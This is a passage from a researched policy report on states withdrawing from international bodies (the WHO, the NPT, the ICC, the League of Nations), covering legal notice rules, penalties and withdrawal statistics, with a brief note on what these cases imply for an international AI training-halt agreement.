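The assembly adopted a resolution by consensus that called for an independent review of the response. The United States thus got the review that Trump's letter had endorsed, though many other governments wanted it too. Otherwise the ultimatum seems to have backfired. The Geneva Observer judged in *After a successful World Health Assembly, Trump threatens WHO funding* (2020) that Trump had inadvertently "solidified support around WHO". According to KFF Health News's press summary, Tedros told the assembly that he wanted accountability "more than anyone" and would continue to lead the response.

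On 29 May Andrew Bremberg, the US ambassador in Geneva, gave Tedros a list of seven demands, which American officials expected to open discreet negotiations. Hours later Trump announced that the United States was ending its relationship with the WHO, according to a New York Times account reprinted in the Deccan Herald as *Donald Trump gave WHO a list of demands* (2020). Michigan Public's *WHO's Measured Reaction To Trump's Pledge To Cut U.S. Ties* (2020) reported that Tedros learned of the decision from Trump's press briefing.

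Trump announced the exit only eleven days into the 30-day ultimatum. He said that the WHO had refused to make the reforms he had requested, though it had received the list that same day. The early announcement gave up most of the leverage his threat had given him, because Tedros could no longer expect to keep the United States in by agreeing to the demands. Any concession would also have looked like surrender to one member. American and Western officials later said that Tedros had made none.

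Leaving was also a poor way to reduce China's influence. The WHO would still have needed Chinese data, and it would have lost its largest donor and the member most willing to criticise China. Xi Jinping had pledged $2 billion over two years to fight the pandemic.

On 6 July 2020, the United States formally notified the UN Secretary-General, who keeps the WHO Constitution's official records, that it was leaving the WHO. The exit would take effect on 6 July 2021, according to Dujarric (2020), in *Note to Correspondents in answer to questions regarding the World Health Organization*. It would take a year because in 1948 the United States had reserved the right to leave on one year's notice, with its dues paid. Lamar Alexander, the Republican chair of the Senate health committee, publicly disagreed with the decision, according to another KFF summary.

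### How an election reversed the exit

In October 2020, *Trump Administration Submits Notice of U.S. Withdrawal from the World Health Organization* pointed out that the United States could revoke the notice before it took effect, for instance if Trump lost the November election. He lost, and on 20 January 2021 his successor wrote to the Secretary-General. Biden (2021) called the letter a "retraction" of the July notice and said that the United States intended to remain a member. The United Nations informed the other parties the next day in *United States of America* (2021), a notification headed "withdrawal of notification of withdrawal".

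The reversal came 198 days after the notice, with 167 days still to run. A shorter notice period would have changed the outcome. Under the three months' notice that the NPT requires, the United States would have left on 6 October 2020, four weeks before the election. Even a six-month period would have ended on 6 January 2021, two weeks before Biden took office. In either case, the United States would have had to rejoin the organisation under Biden, and other members could have asked for something in return.

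Biden's letter cancelled the notice, which avoided the ambiguity North Korea created in 1993 by only suspending its own. When Trump decided to leave again in January 2025, the United States gave a new notice and the one-year notice period started over.

The one-year notice period preserved American membership in 2021 only because Trump gave notice late in his term. If he had done so before 20 January 2020, the exit would have taken effect before Biden could stop it. A new government can reconsider if it takes office before the period ends, but a president who gives notice early in a term will normally still be in office when it expires. The delay also did little to reduce the immediate financial harm to the WHO, because Trump had frozen American funding almost three months before he gave notice. By the end of July 2020 the United States owed the organisation about $99 million, including arrears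 from earlier years.

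## The United States and the WHO, 2025 to 2026: a completed exit and its costs

On 20 January 2025, the first day of his second term, Trump signed Executive Order 14155 to take the United States out of the WHO again. The UN Secretary-General received the notice on 22 January. No presidential election fell within the one-year notice period this time, and on 22 January 2026 the United States announced that it had left. It had not paid its dues for 2024 or 2025, which came to about $260 million. The WHO's other members have yet to accept that US membership is over.

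The stated reasons for leaving had hardly changed since 2020. In its *Fact Sheet*, the US health department (HHS) cited the WHO's handling of COVID-19, its refusal to reform and its lack of independence. As in 2020, the government stopped funding the WHO long before the exit date. It also recalled its staff from WHO offices and suspended or ended hundreds of joint activities.

### The 1948 condition

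The WHO Constitution, which governments adopted in 1946, has no withdrawal clause. Steven Solomon, the WHO's legal officer, told reporters that the drafters wanted a universal organisation because disease crosses borders (Cullinan, 2026, *Member States to Discuss US Withdrawal from WHO*). They recognised that a member might leave if it could not accept a later amendment, but provided no general right to withdraw.

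This worried the US Congress, so when it approved membership in June 1948, it reserved a right to withdraw on one year's notice, provided that American financial obligations "shall be met in full for the Organization's current fiscal year". President Truman accepted the Constitution on that condition, and the first World Health Assembly, the yearly meeting of all members, approved the acceptance unanimously. No other member has such a right. *Has the U.S. Actually Withdrawn from the World Health Organization?*, a legal analysis in Just Security, recounts that an early Senate draft allowed only 90 days' notice. The chair of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee explained in 1947 that the duty to pay would keep an American departure from abruptly upsetting the organisation's finances.

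### Whether the United States has left

The American government considers the matter closed. Its fact sheet mentions the year's notice but not the condition about dues. The secretary of state and the health secretary, Rubio and Kennedy, in *Joint Statement by Secretary of State Rubio*, complained that the WHO had not approved the withdrawal, claimed that the United States owed it compensation, and would not hand over the American flag from its headquarters. (The US mission in Geneva later said that the flag was on its way home.)

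Tedros, the WHO's Director-General, reported to the members in January 2026 that they need not recognise the exit until the United States paid, but he left them to decide two points. The first is which year counts as the "current" one. The United States must pay its 2025 dues of $130.3 million if it is the year of the notice, or its 2026 dues if it is the year the exit takes effect. The clause covers the $130.3 million for 2024, which the Biden administration left unpaid, only if it refers to all arrears. The second point is whether payment is a precondition of leaving or a debt that the United States still owes after it has left.

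According to Just Security's analysis, payment is a precondition for withdrawal, so the United States is still a member. This seems the more natural reading, since the words "provided, however" tie payment to the right to withdraw. The notice that the United Nations circulated in January 2025 does not settle the matter, because it gives 22 January 2026 as the date of effect "pursuant to the provisions" of the 1948 resolution, which include the duty to pay.

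The dispute has few immediate consequences. If the United States is still a member, its unpaid dues keep growing, and a later government could resume its seat without reapplying. If it has left, it still owes dues for its years as a member. The WHO has no way to collect the money in either case.

### How the members responded

In February 2026, the WHO's 34-member Executive Board was supposed to advise the Assembly on the American exit, but it took no position. Israel was the only board member to speak about it. AFP's *WHO assembly to decide on US withdrawal in May* (2026) quotes Israel's ambassador, who saw "no valid reason to further discuss this matter". China, which was not on the board, said it was astonished by the silence and insisted that members "cannot enter or exit at their will".

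In May, the Assembly treated the United States as a member in arrears. The WHO can suspend a state's vote when its arrears reach its dues for the previous two full years. One of the Assembly's two main committees agreed to suspend the American vote from May 2027 if the dues for 2024 and 2025 remained unpaid. The same resolution covered nine other debtors, including Nigeria and Panama. Gian Luca Burci, a former WHO legal counsel, called the decision "consequential" because it implied that the WHO had not accepted the withdrawal (Health Policy Watch, *World Health Assembly to Suspend USA's Voting Rights, Retains Iran's*).

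Burci's inference is reasonable, since only a member has a vote that can be suspended. But the committee adopted the resolution without debate, and no delegate mentioned the American withdrawal. The members applied a routine rule about debts and avoided ruling on membership. The penalty also has little effect on a government that no longer attends.

### Argentina's notice

Argentina followed the United States, though it had not reserved any right to leave. Its foreign minister signed a letter on 25 February 2025 giving one year's notice and relying on the Vienna Convention, and the UN received it on 17 March. WHO's *Collaboration within the United Nations system and with other intergovernmental organizations* (2025) reproduces the letter and describes the UN's reply. The UN's legal counsel said that the Secretary-General could not determine whether to accept the notice, because the WHO Constitution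 has no withdrawal clause and there was no identical precedent. She asked the Assembly for guidance, and it postponed the question for a year.

To invoke the Vienna Convention's exceptions for treaties with no exit clause, Argentina can cite Waldock's view that states should be able to leave international organisations. But the WHO's history weakens this argument, because its drafters deliberately omitted a withdrawal clause, and Congress would have had little reason to insist on a special right to withdraw in 1948 if every member already had one. Tedros advised members not to accept Argentina's notice as effective.

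The Executive Board nevertheless sent the Assembly a draft by Argentina and Israel that would have acknowledged Argentina's withdrawal. Australia and Switzerland wanted the legal questions answered first. At the Assembly in May 2026, Paraguay proposed recognising the withdrawal, while a group led by Norway preferred to leave Argentina's status ambiguous. *World Health Assembly Declines to Recognize Argentina's Withdrawal From WHO* (Sassmannshausen, 2026) reports that the two sides negotiated for a day and agreed on a text that took note of Argentina's notice but considered no further action "desirable" for now. Members also said that Argentina's cooperation would always be welcome.

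Argentina considers itself out of the WHO but has kept its membership of the Pan American Health Organization, an older body that also serves as the WHO's office for the Americas and runs a fund through which governments buy vaccines together. Think Global Health warns that other Latin American governments could do the same, keeping the regional benefits while dropping the global obligations. By May 2026 none of them had given notice. Israel had told the WHO's board that it faced public pressure to leave.

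### The Soviet bloc precedent

The WHO has handled disputed departures this way before. In 1949 and 1950 the Soviet Union, Ukraine, Byelorussia, Bulgaria, Romania, Albania and Czechoslovakia announced that they were leaving. Several other states followed, which probably explains Helfer's total of nine. The WHO refused to accept the departures and listed the states as "inactive members". This allowed them to resume their seats a few years later by paying part of the dues they had missed.

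The arrangement let the departing governments say that they had left while the WHO still claimed to be universal. When they returned, they did not have to go through a new accession, in which other members might have set conditions. A future American president could benefit from the same treatment.

However, inactive membership makes leaving cheaper. A state that expects to settle its debt at a discount can stop paying for several years and return with its rights intact. The Soviet bloc's absence can only have cost the WHO part of its budget, but the United States was its largest donor. By the health department's figures, American dues had recently averaged about $111 million a year and voluntary contributions about $570 million. If the WHO again forgives most of the missed dues, other large contributors may conclude that they too can leave for a while.

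### Whether reform can win a member back

When the United States gave notice, WHO members had already begun to make some of the changes that critics demanded after COVID-19. In June 2024 they amended the International Health Regulations, adding a "pandemic emergency", a level of alert above the one Tedros had declared in January 2020. But the amendments did not add the intermediate level below a full emergency that the 2020 emergency committee had asked for, or give WHO investigators the guaranteed access to outbreaks that the Independent Panel had recommended.

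Amendments to the regulations take effect for every member that does not reject them by a deadline. The United States rejected these in July 2025, halfway through its notice period. Rubio and Kennedy objected that the amendments gave the WHO too much influence over American health policy and did too little to protect the organization from political pressure, especially from China.

These objections are hard to satisfy together. To stand up to China, the WHO would have needed stronger powers to obtain data and send investigators. As a universal organisation, it would have held those powers over the United States as well, which would almost certainly have conflicted with Washington's view of sovereignty. The members could have made the WHO more independent in other ways, such as by changing how it chooses its leaders or raises its money.

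The American complaint about money had a stronger basis, but the WHO was already addressing part of it. The United States paid 22 per cent of all dues. WHO's *Assessed contributions* (2025), a draft calculation from that February, raised China's share from about 15 per cent to 20 per cent. Together with a general increase in dues, this would have raised China's yearly bill from $88 million to $138 million, nearly equal to the American one. More than four-fifths of American funding was voluntary, and the United States could have cut that part without leaving.

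Tedros tried to keep negotiations open by inviting American suggestions for reform at the Executive Board's meeting in February 2025, VOV World reported. *WHO Director General Appeals Once More to United States* (Fletcher, 2025) reports that he again asked the United States to reconsider when the meeting closed. According to Third World Network, which follows trade and health negotiations for developing countries, several governments disliked reforming the WHO to please a departing state because this would call the organization's integrity and independence into question.

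They had reason to worry, since a concession to a member that threatens to leave invites others to make the same threat. But perhaps no concession would have kept the United States in the WHO. Rubio and Kennedy called the organization "beyond repair" and presented the exit as a campaign promise kept. A government that gains politically from leaving has little reason to accept reforms in return for staying.

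Reform may appeal more to a later administration. Peter Singer, a former adviser to Tedros, wants the WHO to test its decisions against opposing views and work harder to keep the public's trust. He sees the election of a new Director-General in May 2027 as an opportunity. But the United States can change its mind without any reform, as it did in 2021, when Biden reversed the withdrawal before the members had amended anything.

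### What the exit cost the WHO

The WHO had to shrink because it lost large American payments. The United States contributed $1,284 million in 2022 and 2023. For 2024 and 2025 the WHO expected $751 million, including $490 million in voluntary money that the Biden administration had promised. The $751 million was about 11 per cent of the $6,834 million programme budget given in WHO's *Financing and implementation of the Programme budget 2024–2025* (2025). The same document reports that by September 2024 the WHO had found or expected to find 89 per cent of the money for its core programmes, a better position than at the same point two years earlier, so it was not already in crisis.

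The WHO first proposed to spend $5.3 billion on those programmes in 2026 and 2027. The Executive Board cut this to $4.9 billion soon after the American notice, and in May 2025 the Assembly approved $4.2 billion, 21 per cent below the original proposal. Tedros said in January 2026 that the WHO still lacked $1.05 billion of the $4.2 billion.

The members also agreed to raise dues by 20 per cent, as the WHO (2025) announced. WHO planners had assumed that the United States would pay nothing and had decided not to divide its share among the other members. The other members had paid 78 per cent of dues, so a 20 per cent increase brings in about 94 per cent of the old total and replaces most of the American dues. It could not replace American voluntary contributions, which had been about five times as large as American dues.

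Much of the cut fell on staff. The WHO eliminated about 22 per cent of its posts, according to Cullinan's report, and halved its senior management. Particle News' *WHO Board Weighs U.S. Withdrawal as Agency Seeks $1 Billion* gives Tedros's count of 1,241 layoffs and 1,162 other departures. The effect on programmes is harder to measure, because American money had supported many of them, including pandemic preparedness. The shortage also slowed new work. In February 2025 the Executive Board held up new initiatives while it reviewed their costs, according to Health Policy Watch's *Argentina Withdraws from WHO, Executive Board Pauses Approval of New Resolutions*.

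The exit caused only part of this damage. Other governments were also short of money, and the United States could have ended its voluntary contributions while remaining a member. The notice period did not reduce the loss, because the payments stopped when it began. Congress had attached the duty to pay in order to prevent that kind of shock, but the duty had no effect in 2025 because the United States was willing to leave with its legal status in dispute.

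### What the United States kept and lost

The United States replaced some of its work through the WHO with direct agreements with other governments. By January 2026 it had signed about 15 health deals, mostly with African countries and worth an estimated $16 billion, as Fletcher reported. The deals are worth far more than its payments to the WHO, but they also replaced aid programmes run by USAID, the American development agency that Trump had closed. A bilateral deal can give the United States more control over how a partner spends the money, but it does not provide information from countries that have not signed one.

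Some technical contact continued. American government scientists took part in the WHO's 2025 consultation on which strains to include in the seasonal flu vaccine, and a senior health official said in January 2026 that this limited involvement might continue. Rubio and Kennedy allowed contact with the WHO "to safeguard the health and safety of the American people". The other members have little reason to exclude American scientists, because they use American data too.

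By leaving, the United States gave up its influence over new WHO rules. In 2025 the World Health Assembly adopted the WHO Pandemic Agreement, a treaty on preparing for future outbreaks, and in 2026 its members were negotiating an annex on detecting dangerous pathogens and sharing vaccines and tests. The results may affect American companies, but the US government has no vote on them.

The United States may also have to pay for information it used to receive as a member. The administration has proposed its own disease surveillance system, which could cost up to three times the country's yearly contributions to the WHO, according to Good Authority's *Hantavirus and Ebola strain a post-Trump global health system*. The system would still depend on access to other countries' hospitals and laboratories, and in a secretive country, American officials would probably learn less than the WHO does.

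### The Ebola emergency of 2026

An Ebola epidemic in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Uganda tested the new arrangements within four months of the exit. On 17 May 2026 Tedros declared an international emergency after health authorities reported more than 300 suspected cases and 88 deaths. The cause was the Bundibugyo virus, a rare form of Ebola with no approved vaccine or treatment.

Tedros acted faster than he had in 2020. He consulted the two countries' health ministers but did not wait for an expert committee. According to the WHO (2026), no Director-General had ever declared an emergency before convening one. After the American exit, he still had the legal authority to declare an emergency and was willing to use it.

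Governments also have to take a declaration seriously, and the evidence from the American response is mixed. Axios' *Ebola outbreak raises alarms about Trump's global health moves* (2026) reports that within days the United States barred non-citizens who had recently been in the Congo, Uganda or South Sudan. The WHO had advised against closing borders. Its advice is not binding, however, and the United States had restricted travel from China in early 2020, against similar advice, while still a member. The entry ban is therefore weak evidence that leaving made American officials less willing to listen to the WHO.

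By July the United States had also announced $270 million in direct aid for the Ebola response, equal to about half of the $518 million that the WHO and Africa's disease control agency were seeking for their six-month plan. KFF's *Comparing U.S. Ebola Outbreak Response Capabilities and Practices Over Time* (2026) found that American funding arrived at least as fast as in earlier Ebola outbreaks. But for the first time, KFF notes, the United States was not formally coordinating its Ebola response with the WHO, although it did coordinate with other UN agencies.

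This probably made the response harder to organise, since two large efforts had to avoid duplicating or missing work in the same districts. It may also have delayed the United States. *The WHO and Ebola*, a think-tank article from the Christensen Institute, reports that American officials learned of the outbreak nine days after the WHO did. Membership might not have closed this gap, because the closure of USAID had also removed American contacts on the ground.

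The same difficulty affects claims about why the outbreak went undetected for about four weeks. *The Ebola Outbreak Is a Test of International Health Cooperation*, from the Chicago Council on Global Affairs, cites reporting that the closure of USAID probably delayed detection. Tom Frieden, a former director of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, thought it "simplistic" to tie the late detection to the administration's actions. Even if the closure did delay detection, the United States could have closed USAID without leaving the WHO.

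By 17 November the epidemic had caused more than 11,000 cases and 5,400 deaths in the Congo, according to the WHO (2026). Uganda had controlled its part of the outbreak by the summer. This contrast suggests that local conditions mattered a great deal. In late November the WHO was still calling for better security in the Congo and faster research. With a fifth fewer posts, the WHO was surely less able to help, but we cannot tell from the case numbers how much of the epidemic's growth the cuts caused.

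The declaration was also politically easy. The Congo and Uganda had confirmed the outbreak and needed foreign help, so Tedros did not have to overrule a powerful government or accuse one of hiding data. The American exit could matter more if the next dangerous outbreak began in China. China is now set to pay the largest share of the remaining members' dues, and a Director-General would have to declare an emergency there after the member most willing to criticise China had left.

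## The Philippines and the International Criminal Court: an exit that did not end the case

The Philippines left the International Criminal Court (ICC) on 17 March 2019. Six years later, Philippine authorities arrested Rodrigo Duterte, the president who had withdrawn the country, and sent him to The Hague. His trial opened on 30 November 2026. The court could try him because its founding treaty, the Rome Statute, lets it continue with matters it took up before a member left. But it gained custody of him only because a later Philippine government chose to hand him over.

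### From the inquiry to the trial

The ICC tries individuals, not states, for crimes against humanity and other grave international crimes. The Philippines joined on 1 November 2011. On 8 February 2018 the court's prosecutor, Fatou Bensouda, announced a preliminary examination of killings in Duterte's "war on drugs". In a preliminary examination, the prosecutor decides whether to ask judges for a full investigation. The government gave notice of withdrawal 37 days later, on 17 March, before anyone at the court had made a finding against the Philippines or Duterte. ICC judges later concluded that the prosecutor's announcement had led directly to the decision to leave.

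The exit took effect after the statute's one-year notice period, while the examination was still open. Bensouda asked for an investigation in May 2021, and the judges authorised it on 15 September 2021, two and a half years after the Philippines left. The investigation covered alleged crimes from 1 November 2011 to 16 March 2019, the period of Philippine membership.

The Philippines then asked the court to defer to the country's own investigations. The prosecutor suspended work but decided that no genuine national investigation was taking place (Ochoa 2026, *A Not So Clean Break*). In January 2023 the judges let the prosecutor resume. The government appealed, arguing in part that the court no longer had jurisdiction, and lost by three votes to two on 18 July 2023.

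The three judges in the majority did not decide what effect the exit had. According to Opinio Juris' *ICC Appeal Judgment on the Philippines* (2023), they held that the Philippines had not properly raised the point in the lower chamber, which had made no new ruling on jurisdiction and had only recalled its 2021 findings. The two dissenting judges would have decided the question in the Philippines' favour. The court therefore sought Duterte's arrest while its power to try him was still in doubt.

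Judges issued a secret warrant on 7 March 2025, and Duterte was in the court's custody by 12 March. The Appeals Chamber rejected his lawyers' challenge to the court's jurisdiction on 22 April 2026. The next day, other judges unanimously confirmed three counts of crimes against humanity, according to the ICC's *Situation in the Philippines* (2026). The same statement reports that medical experts found Duterte, who is 81, fit to stand trial.

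The charges concern murders allegedly committed while Duterte was mayor of Davao and later president. He pleaded not guilty to all charges, AFP reported in *Duterte pleads not guilty at start of blockbuster ICC trial* (2026). Anderson (2026), in *Duterte at the ICC*, calls this the court's highest-level trial. The trial is taking place while the court is under sweeping American sanctions, according to AFP's *Five key things to know about the Duterte ICC trial* (2026).

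### Whether an inquiry keeps a case alive

Article 127 of the Rome Statute governs withdrawal. Its second paragraph, like the general law of treaties, preserves the obligations that a state incurred as a member. It also contains two more specific rules:

- The exit does not affect the state's cooperation with investigations and proceedings that began before the exit took effect.
- The exit does not prejudice the court's continued consideration of "any matter which was already under consideration by the Court" before that date.

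The judges authorised the Philippine investigation after the country had left the court. Under the rule on withdrawal, the court could try Duterte only if Bensouda's preliminary examination counted as a matter already under consideration when the country left.

The five appeal judges agreed that a state accepts the court's jurisdiction over crimes committed while it is a member, but that it must normally still be a member when the court begins to exercise that jurisdiction. In the ICC's *Judgment on the appeal of Mr Rodrigo Roa Duterte* (2026), four of them held that Article 127(2) nevertheless preserved the case.

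They relied first on the wording, reasoning that "any matter" is broad and that the statute lists the prosecutor's office as one of the court's four organs, so a matter before the prosecutor can be "under consideration by the Court". The defence objected that the French text uses the narrower word *affaires*. The majority answered that when language versions differ, the Vienna Convention calls for the meaning that best reconciles them in light of the treaty's purpose, which need not be the narrowest.

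The majority treated the preliminary examination and the investigation as two parts of one procedure. The prosecutor must complete an examination before seeking an investigation on her own initiative, and must apply to the judges if she finds a reasonable basis for one. The majority also argued that if an examination did not count, a government could escape the court by giving notice of withdrawal as soon as it learned that the prosecutor was looking into its conduct, which would undermine the statute's purpose of ending impunity.

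The fifth judge, one of the two dissenters of 2023, would have ended the case. Lordkipanidze (2026), in *Partly Dissenting Opinion of Judge Gocha Lordkipanidze*, considered preliminary examinations too informal to engage the court's jurisdiction, so in his view a matter comes under the court's consideration only when judges authorise an investigation. The statute already guards against a hasty exit by making the state wait a year, and he thought this gave the prosecutor enough time to finish an examination and the judges enough time to rule. He warned that the majority's reading would let the court start a case against a former member at any time.

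The majority's reading fits the text better. If the drafters had meant only authorised investigations, they could have repeated the word "investigations", which appears earlier in the same sentence. The year's notice is also a doubtful safeguard, because Bensouda needed more than three years to complete the Philippine examination, and a government that knew the prosecutor had only one year could withhold records until it ended.

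But Lordkipanidze is right that the majority's rule has no end date. The majority claimed that its reading gives states a "clear timeline", but that reading sets a deadline only for starting an examination, and the prosecutor can then take as long as she likes. Duterte's lawyer, Nicholas Kaufman, complained to reporters that an investigation could now open "even twenty years down the line", according to GMA News. He also said that the judgment leaves unclear when an examination becomes a matter before the court. The majority noted that Bensouda had announced her examination publicly and taken several procedural steps, some involving judges, but did not say how much less would have been enough. A prosecutor could be tempted to open a minimal examination of any state that gives notice of withdrawal, to keep the option of a case.

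### Why the rule did not secure the arrest

The judgment established that the court could try Duterte, but did not settle whether the Philippines had to arrest him. The rule on cooperation covers investigations and proceedings that began before the exit, and the Philippine investigation began afterwards. Lawyers could argue that the preliminary examination counted as a "proceeding", since the majority treated it as part of the same procedure. The Appeals Chamber did not need to decide this, because Duterte was already in The Hague.

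The Philippine government handed a former president to the ICC without conceding that the court had jurisdiction. The lower chamber had cited the surrender as a sign that the Philippines accepted the court's continuing authority. The appeal judges called this a mistake because Philippine representatives had also said that the court lost its jurisdiction when the country left, but the mistake did not change the result.

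Domestic politics probably explains this better than the law does. Ferdinand Marcos Jr succeeded Duterte in 2022, with Duterte's daughter Sara as his vice president, but the two families had become bitter rivals by the time of the arrest. If their alliance had lasted, the government would have had little reason to act on the warrant. Article 127(2) kept the case open through the change of government and until the new government had a motive to cooperate.

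In 2021 the Philippine Supreme Court stated that the ICC retained jurisdiction over acts by government officials up to the date of the exit, which made cooperation easier to defend. Karnavas's *The Duterte Jurisdictional Judgment* argues that the Supreme Court must still decide whether Philippine authorities may lawfully cooperate. The question still matters in practice. According to Parliamentarians for Global Action, a network of legislators, the ICC unsealed a second Philippine warrant in the first half of 2026 and asked states to arrest the suspect.

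### Burundi's refusal to cooperate

Burundi had a clearer duty to cooperate and has ignored it. It gave notice of withdrawal in October 2016, six months after Bensouda had opened a preliminary examination of political violence there. In September 2017 she asked the judges under seal to authorise an investigation. They did so on 25 October, two days before the exit took effect, and published their decision on 9 November. According to the ICC, the investigation covers alleged crimes from 26 April 2015 to 26 October 2017, Burundi's last day as a member.

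This timing avoided the kind of dispute that later arose over the Philippines. Even Lordkipanidze accepts that the court kept its jurisdiction over Burundi, because the judges acted before the exit. The timing also partly supports his view that a year's notice is enough, though Bensouda had a six-month head start in Burundi and only five weeks in the Philippines. Ochoa explains that the judges held that Burundi must cooperate for as long as the investigation and any resulting proceedings last.

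Garowe Online's *Burundi rejects International Criminal Court war crimes investigation* reports that Burundi's justice minister, Aimée Laurentine Kanyana, rejected the investigation and said the government would not cooperate. Experts predicted the prosecutor would struggle to gather evidence. No suspect appears to have reached The Hague in the nine years since, and the party that took Burundi out of the court still governs.

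Remaining a member would not have guaranteed Burundi's cooperation either. Garowe Online notes that an earlier ICC case in Kenya collapsed because the government opposed it, and Kenya had not left the court. The ICC has no police, so it depends on governments to make arrests whether or not the suspect's country is a member. Leaving gave Burundi's government one more argument for refusing, but the government could probably have refused without leaving.

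The court's focus on individuals made it easier for the Philippines to cooperate. Marcos could surrender a political rival without admitting that the state had done wrong or giving up anything his government valued. North Korea or Iran could not satisfy the IAEA so easily, because the agency wanted access to material and sites that they wanted to keep hidden.

### Acts after the exit

The obligations that survive withdrawal under Article 127(2) do not cover new conduct. The charges against Duterte cover conduct only up to 16 March 2019, though he remained president until June 2022. The court could reach later killings in the Philippines only if the country accepted its jurisdiction over them or the Security Council referred them. The same limit applies to Burundi. Ochoa reports that murders, forced disappearances and torture continued there after the exit, and that a UN commission of inquiry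 confirmed that crimes against humanity persisted.

Ochoa argues that the Duterte judgment stops governments from using the threat of withdrawal to influence the prosecutor. It should weaken that threat when an examination is already open, since leaving will no longer end the examination. But a government may also want to leave so that the court cannot examine what it intends to do next.

According to Amnesty International (2026), the military governments of three more states, Burkina Faso, Mali and Niger, gave notice of withdrawal between 18 and 24 June 2026, two months after the judgment. They had announced their intention in September 2025, so their withdrawals are a weak test of whether the ruling deters exits. Mali will remain under an investigation that began in 2013. Article 127(2) will probably not help the court to open an examination of Burkina Faso or Niger if the prosecutor has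 not done so before their exits take effect in June 2027.

The Philippine case is only a limited guide to designing an AI halt. A court can do much of its work after a crime, so it can still punish someone in 2026 for a murder committed in 2016. But a halt has to prevent training before it happens, and a state that had left the agreement would not breach it by starting a new training run.

Even for breaches committed before withdrawal, a penalty six years later would not undo a breakout. A new government might also have less reason to cooperate than Marcos had. He lost nothing of value by giving up Duterte, but a government that took over from one that had broken a halt would inherit the AI system and might want to keep it.

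## What the cases share, where they differ, and how often states leave

Of the six episodes, only the Philippine one ended in an exit whose legal effect is undisputed. In the others, the state suspended or revoked its notice of withdrawal, never gave one, or left on terms that other members have not accepted.

| Case | What the body did | What the state objected to | Notice required and given | Penalty | What the state gained | Did it return? |
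|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| North Korea and the NPT, 1993 | IAEA board demanded access to two sites, then found a breach | Inspection of "military" sites; an American exercise | Three months; suspended with one day left | No UN sanctions | Talks with Washington; years of delay to the inspection | Stayed in, on disputed terms |
| North Korea and the NPT, 2003 | IAEA board demanded renewed safeguards, then found a further breach | American hostility | Three months; one day | None until the 2006 nuclear test | An end to inspections; 45 months without UN sanctions | No; legal status unsettled |
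| Iran and the NPT, 2006 to 2026 | IAEA board made two findings and two referrals | Alleged bias; later, attacks on its sites | Three months; none given | UN sanctions and air strikes, though not for leaving | Far fewer inspections while still a member | Never left |
| United States and the WHO, 2020 | WHO declared the COVID-19 emergency | Late declaration; deference to China | One year; revoked after 198 days | None | Little beyond a review that many others also wanted | Stayed in |
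| United States and the WHO, 2025 | Nothing new | The same complaints; lack of reform | One year, with dues paid; one year, dues unpaid | Possible loss of its vote from May 2027 | Money saved; more control over its health aid | No; exit disputed |
| Philippines and the ICC, 2018 | Prosecutor opened a preliminary examination | The inquiry into drug war killings | One year; one year | None for leaving; trial of its former president | No automatic jurisdiction over later killings | No |

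No state in these cases gave notice in response to a new adverse finding. North Korea and the Philippines did not wait for one, and Iran stayed after both of its findings. A government that expects to lose has some reason to give notice before the finding, since it can then present its departure as a protest against an unfair procedure, and the notice period starts sooner. A body therefore cannot count on keeping a member by delaying its formal finding.

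No state in these cases received a formal penalty simply for leaving. The Security Council punished North Korea for testing a weapon and Iran for enriching uranium, and the WHO's members threatened to suspend the United States' vote over unpaid dues. Leaving is usually lawful, so other governments need a separate offence to justify a penalty.

The cases differ most in whether leaving could give the state what it wanted. North Korea wanted inspectors out and succeeded at once, because inspectors cannot work without entry. Duterte's government wanted to end an inquiry, but the court could continue it from The Hague. The United States wanted the WHO to be tougher on China, but by leaving it gave up its say in how the WHO dealt with China.

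### Japan and the League of Nations

No great power in these six cases was found in breach. The closest older case of a great power leaving after such a finding is Japan's departure from the League of Nations, the predecessor of the UN.

In September 1931 Japanese officers staged an explosion on a railway in Manchuria, in north-eastern China, and blamed it on Chinese troops as a pretext to occupy the region. China appealed to the League of Nations, which sent a commission of inquiry under a British peer, Lord Lytton. The Lytton report, published in October 1932, concluded that Japan's military action on the night of the explosion was not legitimate self-defence, and that Manchukuo, the state Japan had since set up in Manchuria, did not come from a genuine independence movement. It also accepted that Japan had real grievances, and proposed self-government for Manchuria under Chinese sovereignty.

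On 24 February 1933 the League's Assembly adopted a report based on these conclusions by 42 votes to 1, with Siam abstaining. Japan cast the vote against, and its delegation walked out. Japan gave notice of withdrawal on 27 March. The League's Covenant required a departing member to give two years' notice and to have fulfilled its international obligations. The Assembly's report made it hard to argue that Japan had fulfilled them, but the League let the exit take effect in March 1935.

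The Covenant provided for economic sanctions against a member that broke its rules by going to war. The Assembly did not declare that Japan had done this, and asked members only not to recognize Manchukuo. Britain had possessions in Asia to protect, and the United States, whose trade mattered greatly to Japan, did not belong to the League. Japan kept Manchuria until 1945. It also kept the Pacific islands it governed under a League mandate.

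Unlike the states in the table, Japan waited for the verdict before leaving. It had less to fear from one, because no member was ready to enforce it. The long notice period did not bring Japan back, since no government with a different view of Manchuria took office in Tokyo before it ran out. If the League had kept quiet to hold on to Japan, every other member would have seen that a strong state could take territory without even a formal rebuke. That is a reason to doubt the argument that the League lost a leading member for nothing.

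### How often states leave

*Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2026) covers 534 international organisations and counts 488 exits between 1914 and 2022. Of these, 387 were withdrawals and 101 were suspensions, in which the other members remove a state for breaking the rules. Only the withdrawals are comparable with the cases above. The data include only organisations with at least three member states, a founding treaty, a secretariat and regular meetings.

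This comes to three or four withdrawals a year worldwide. The same authors report in Good Authority that withdrawals occurred in 2 per cent of country-years (one country in one year) and that 90 organisations, or 17 per cent, had ever lost a member this way. The rate for a single membership must be much lower, because states belong to many organisations. If a country had 50 memberships and left one organisation in 2 per cent of years, the chance of any given membership ending in a given year would be about one in 2,500.

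The United States leaves international organisations more often than most states. Good Authority counts 18 past US withdrawals, starting in 1919, with never more than two in a year. They were therefore spread over at least nine years, or about 8 per cent of the years since 1919. In January 2026 Trump announced withdrawals from 66 international bodies. Good Authority counts only six of these as organisations, but six withdrawals in one year would still be three times the previous US maximum.

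Withdrawals had not become more common by 2022, even though there were more organisations to leave. They clustered around upheavals. Axis powers and several Latin American countries left the League and the International Labour Organization between 1935 and 1940, and the Soviet bloc left several global bodies between 1949 and 1952.

The two best predictors of withdrawal are a shift in a state's policy preferences away from those of the other members and a decline in its power. The authors explain the second by arguing that a declining state expects to have less influence later, so it bargains hard while it can. Nationalist and populist governments complain more but have not left at a consistently higher rate. The authors also did not find that organisations with more authority lose more members, though other researchers disagree.

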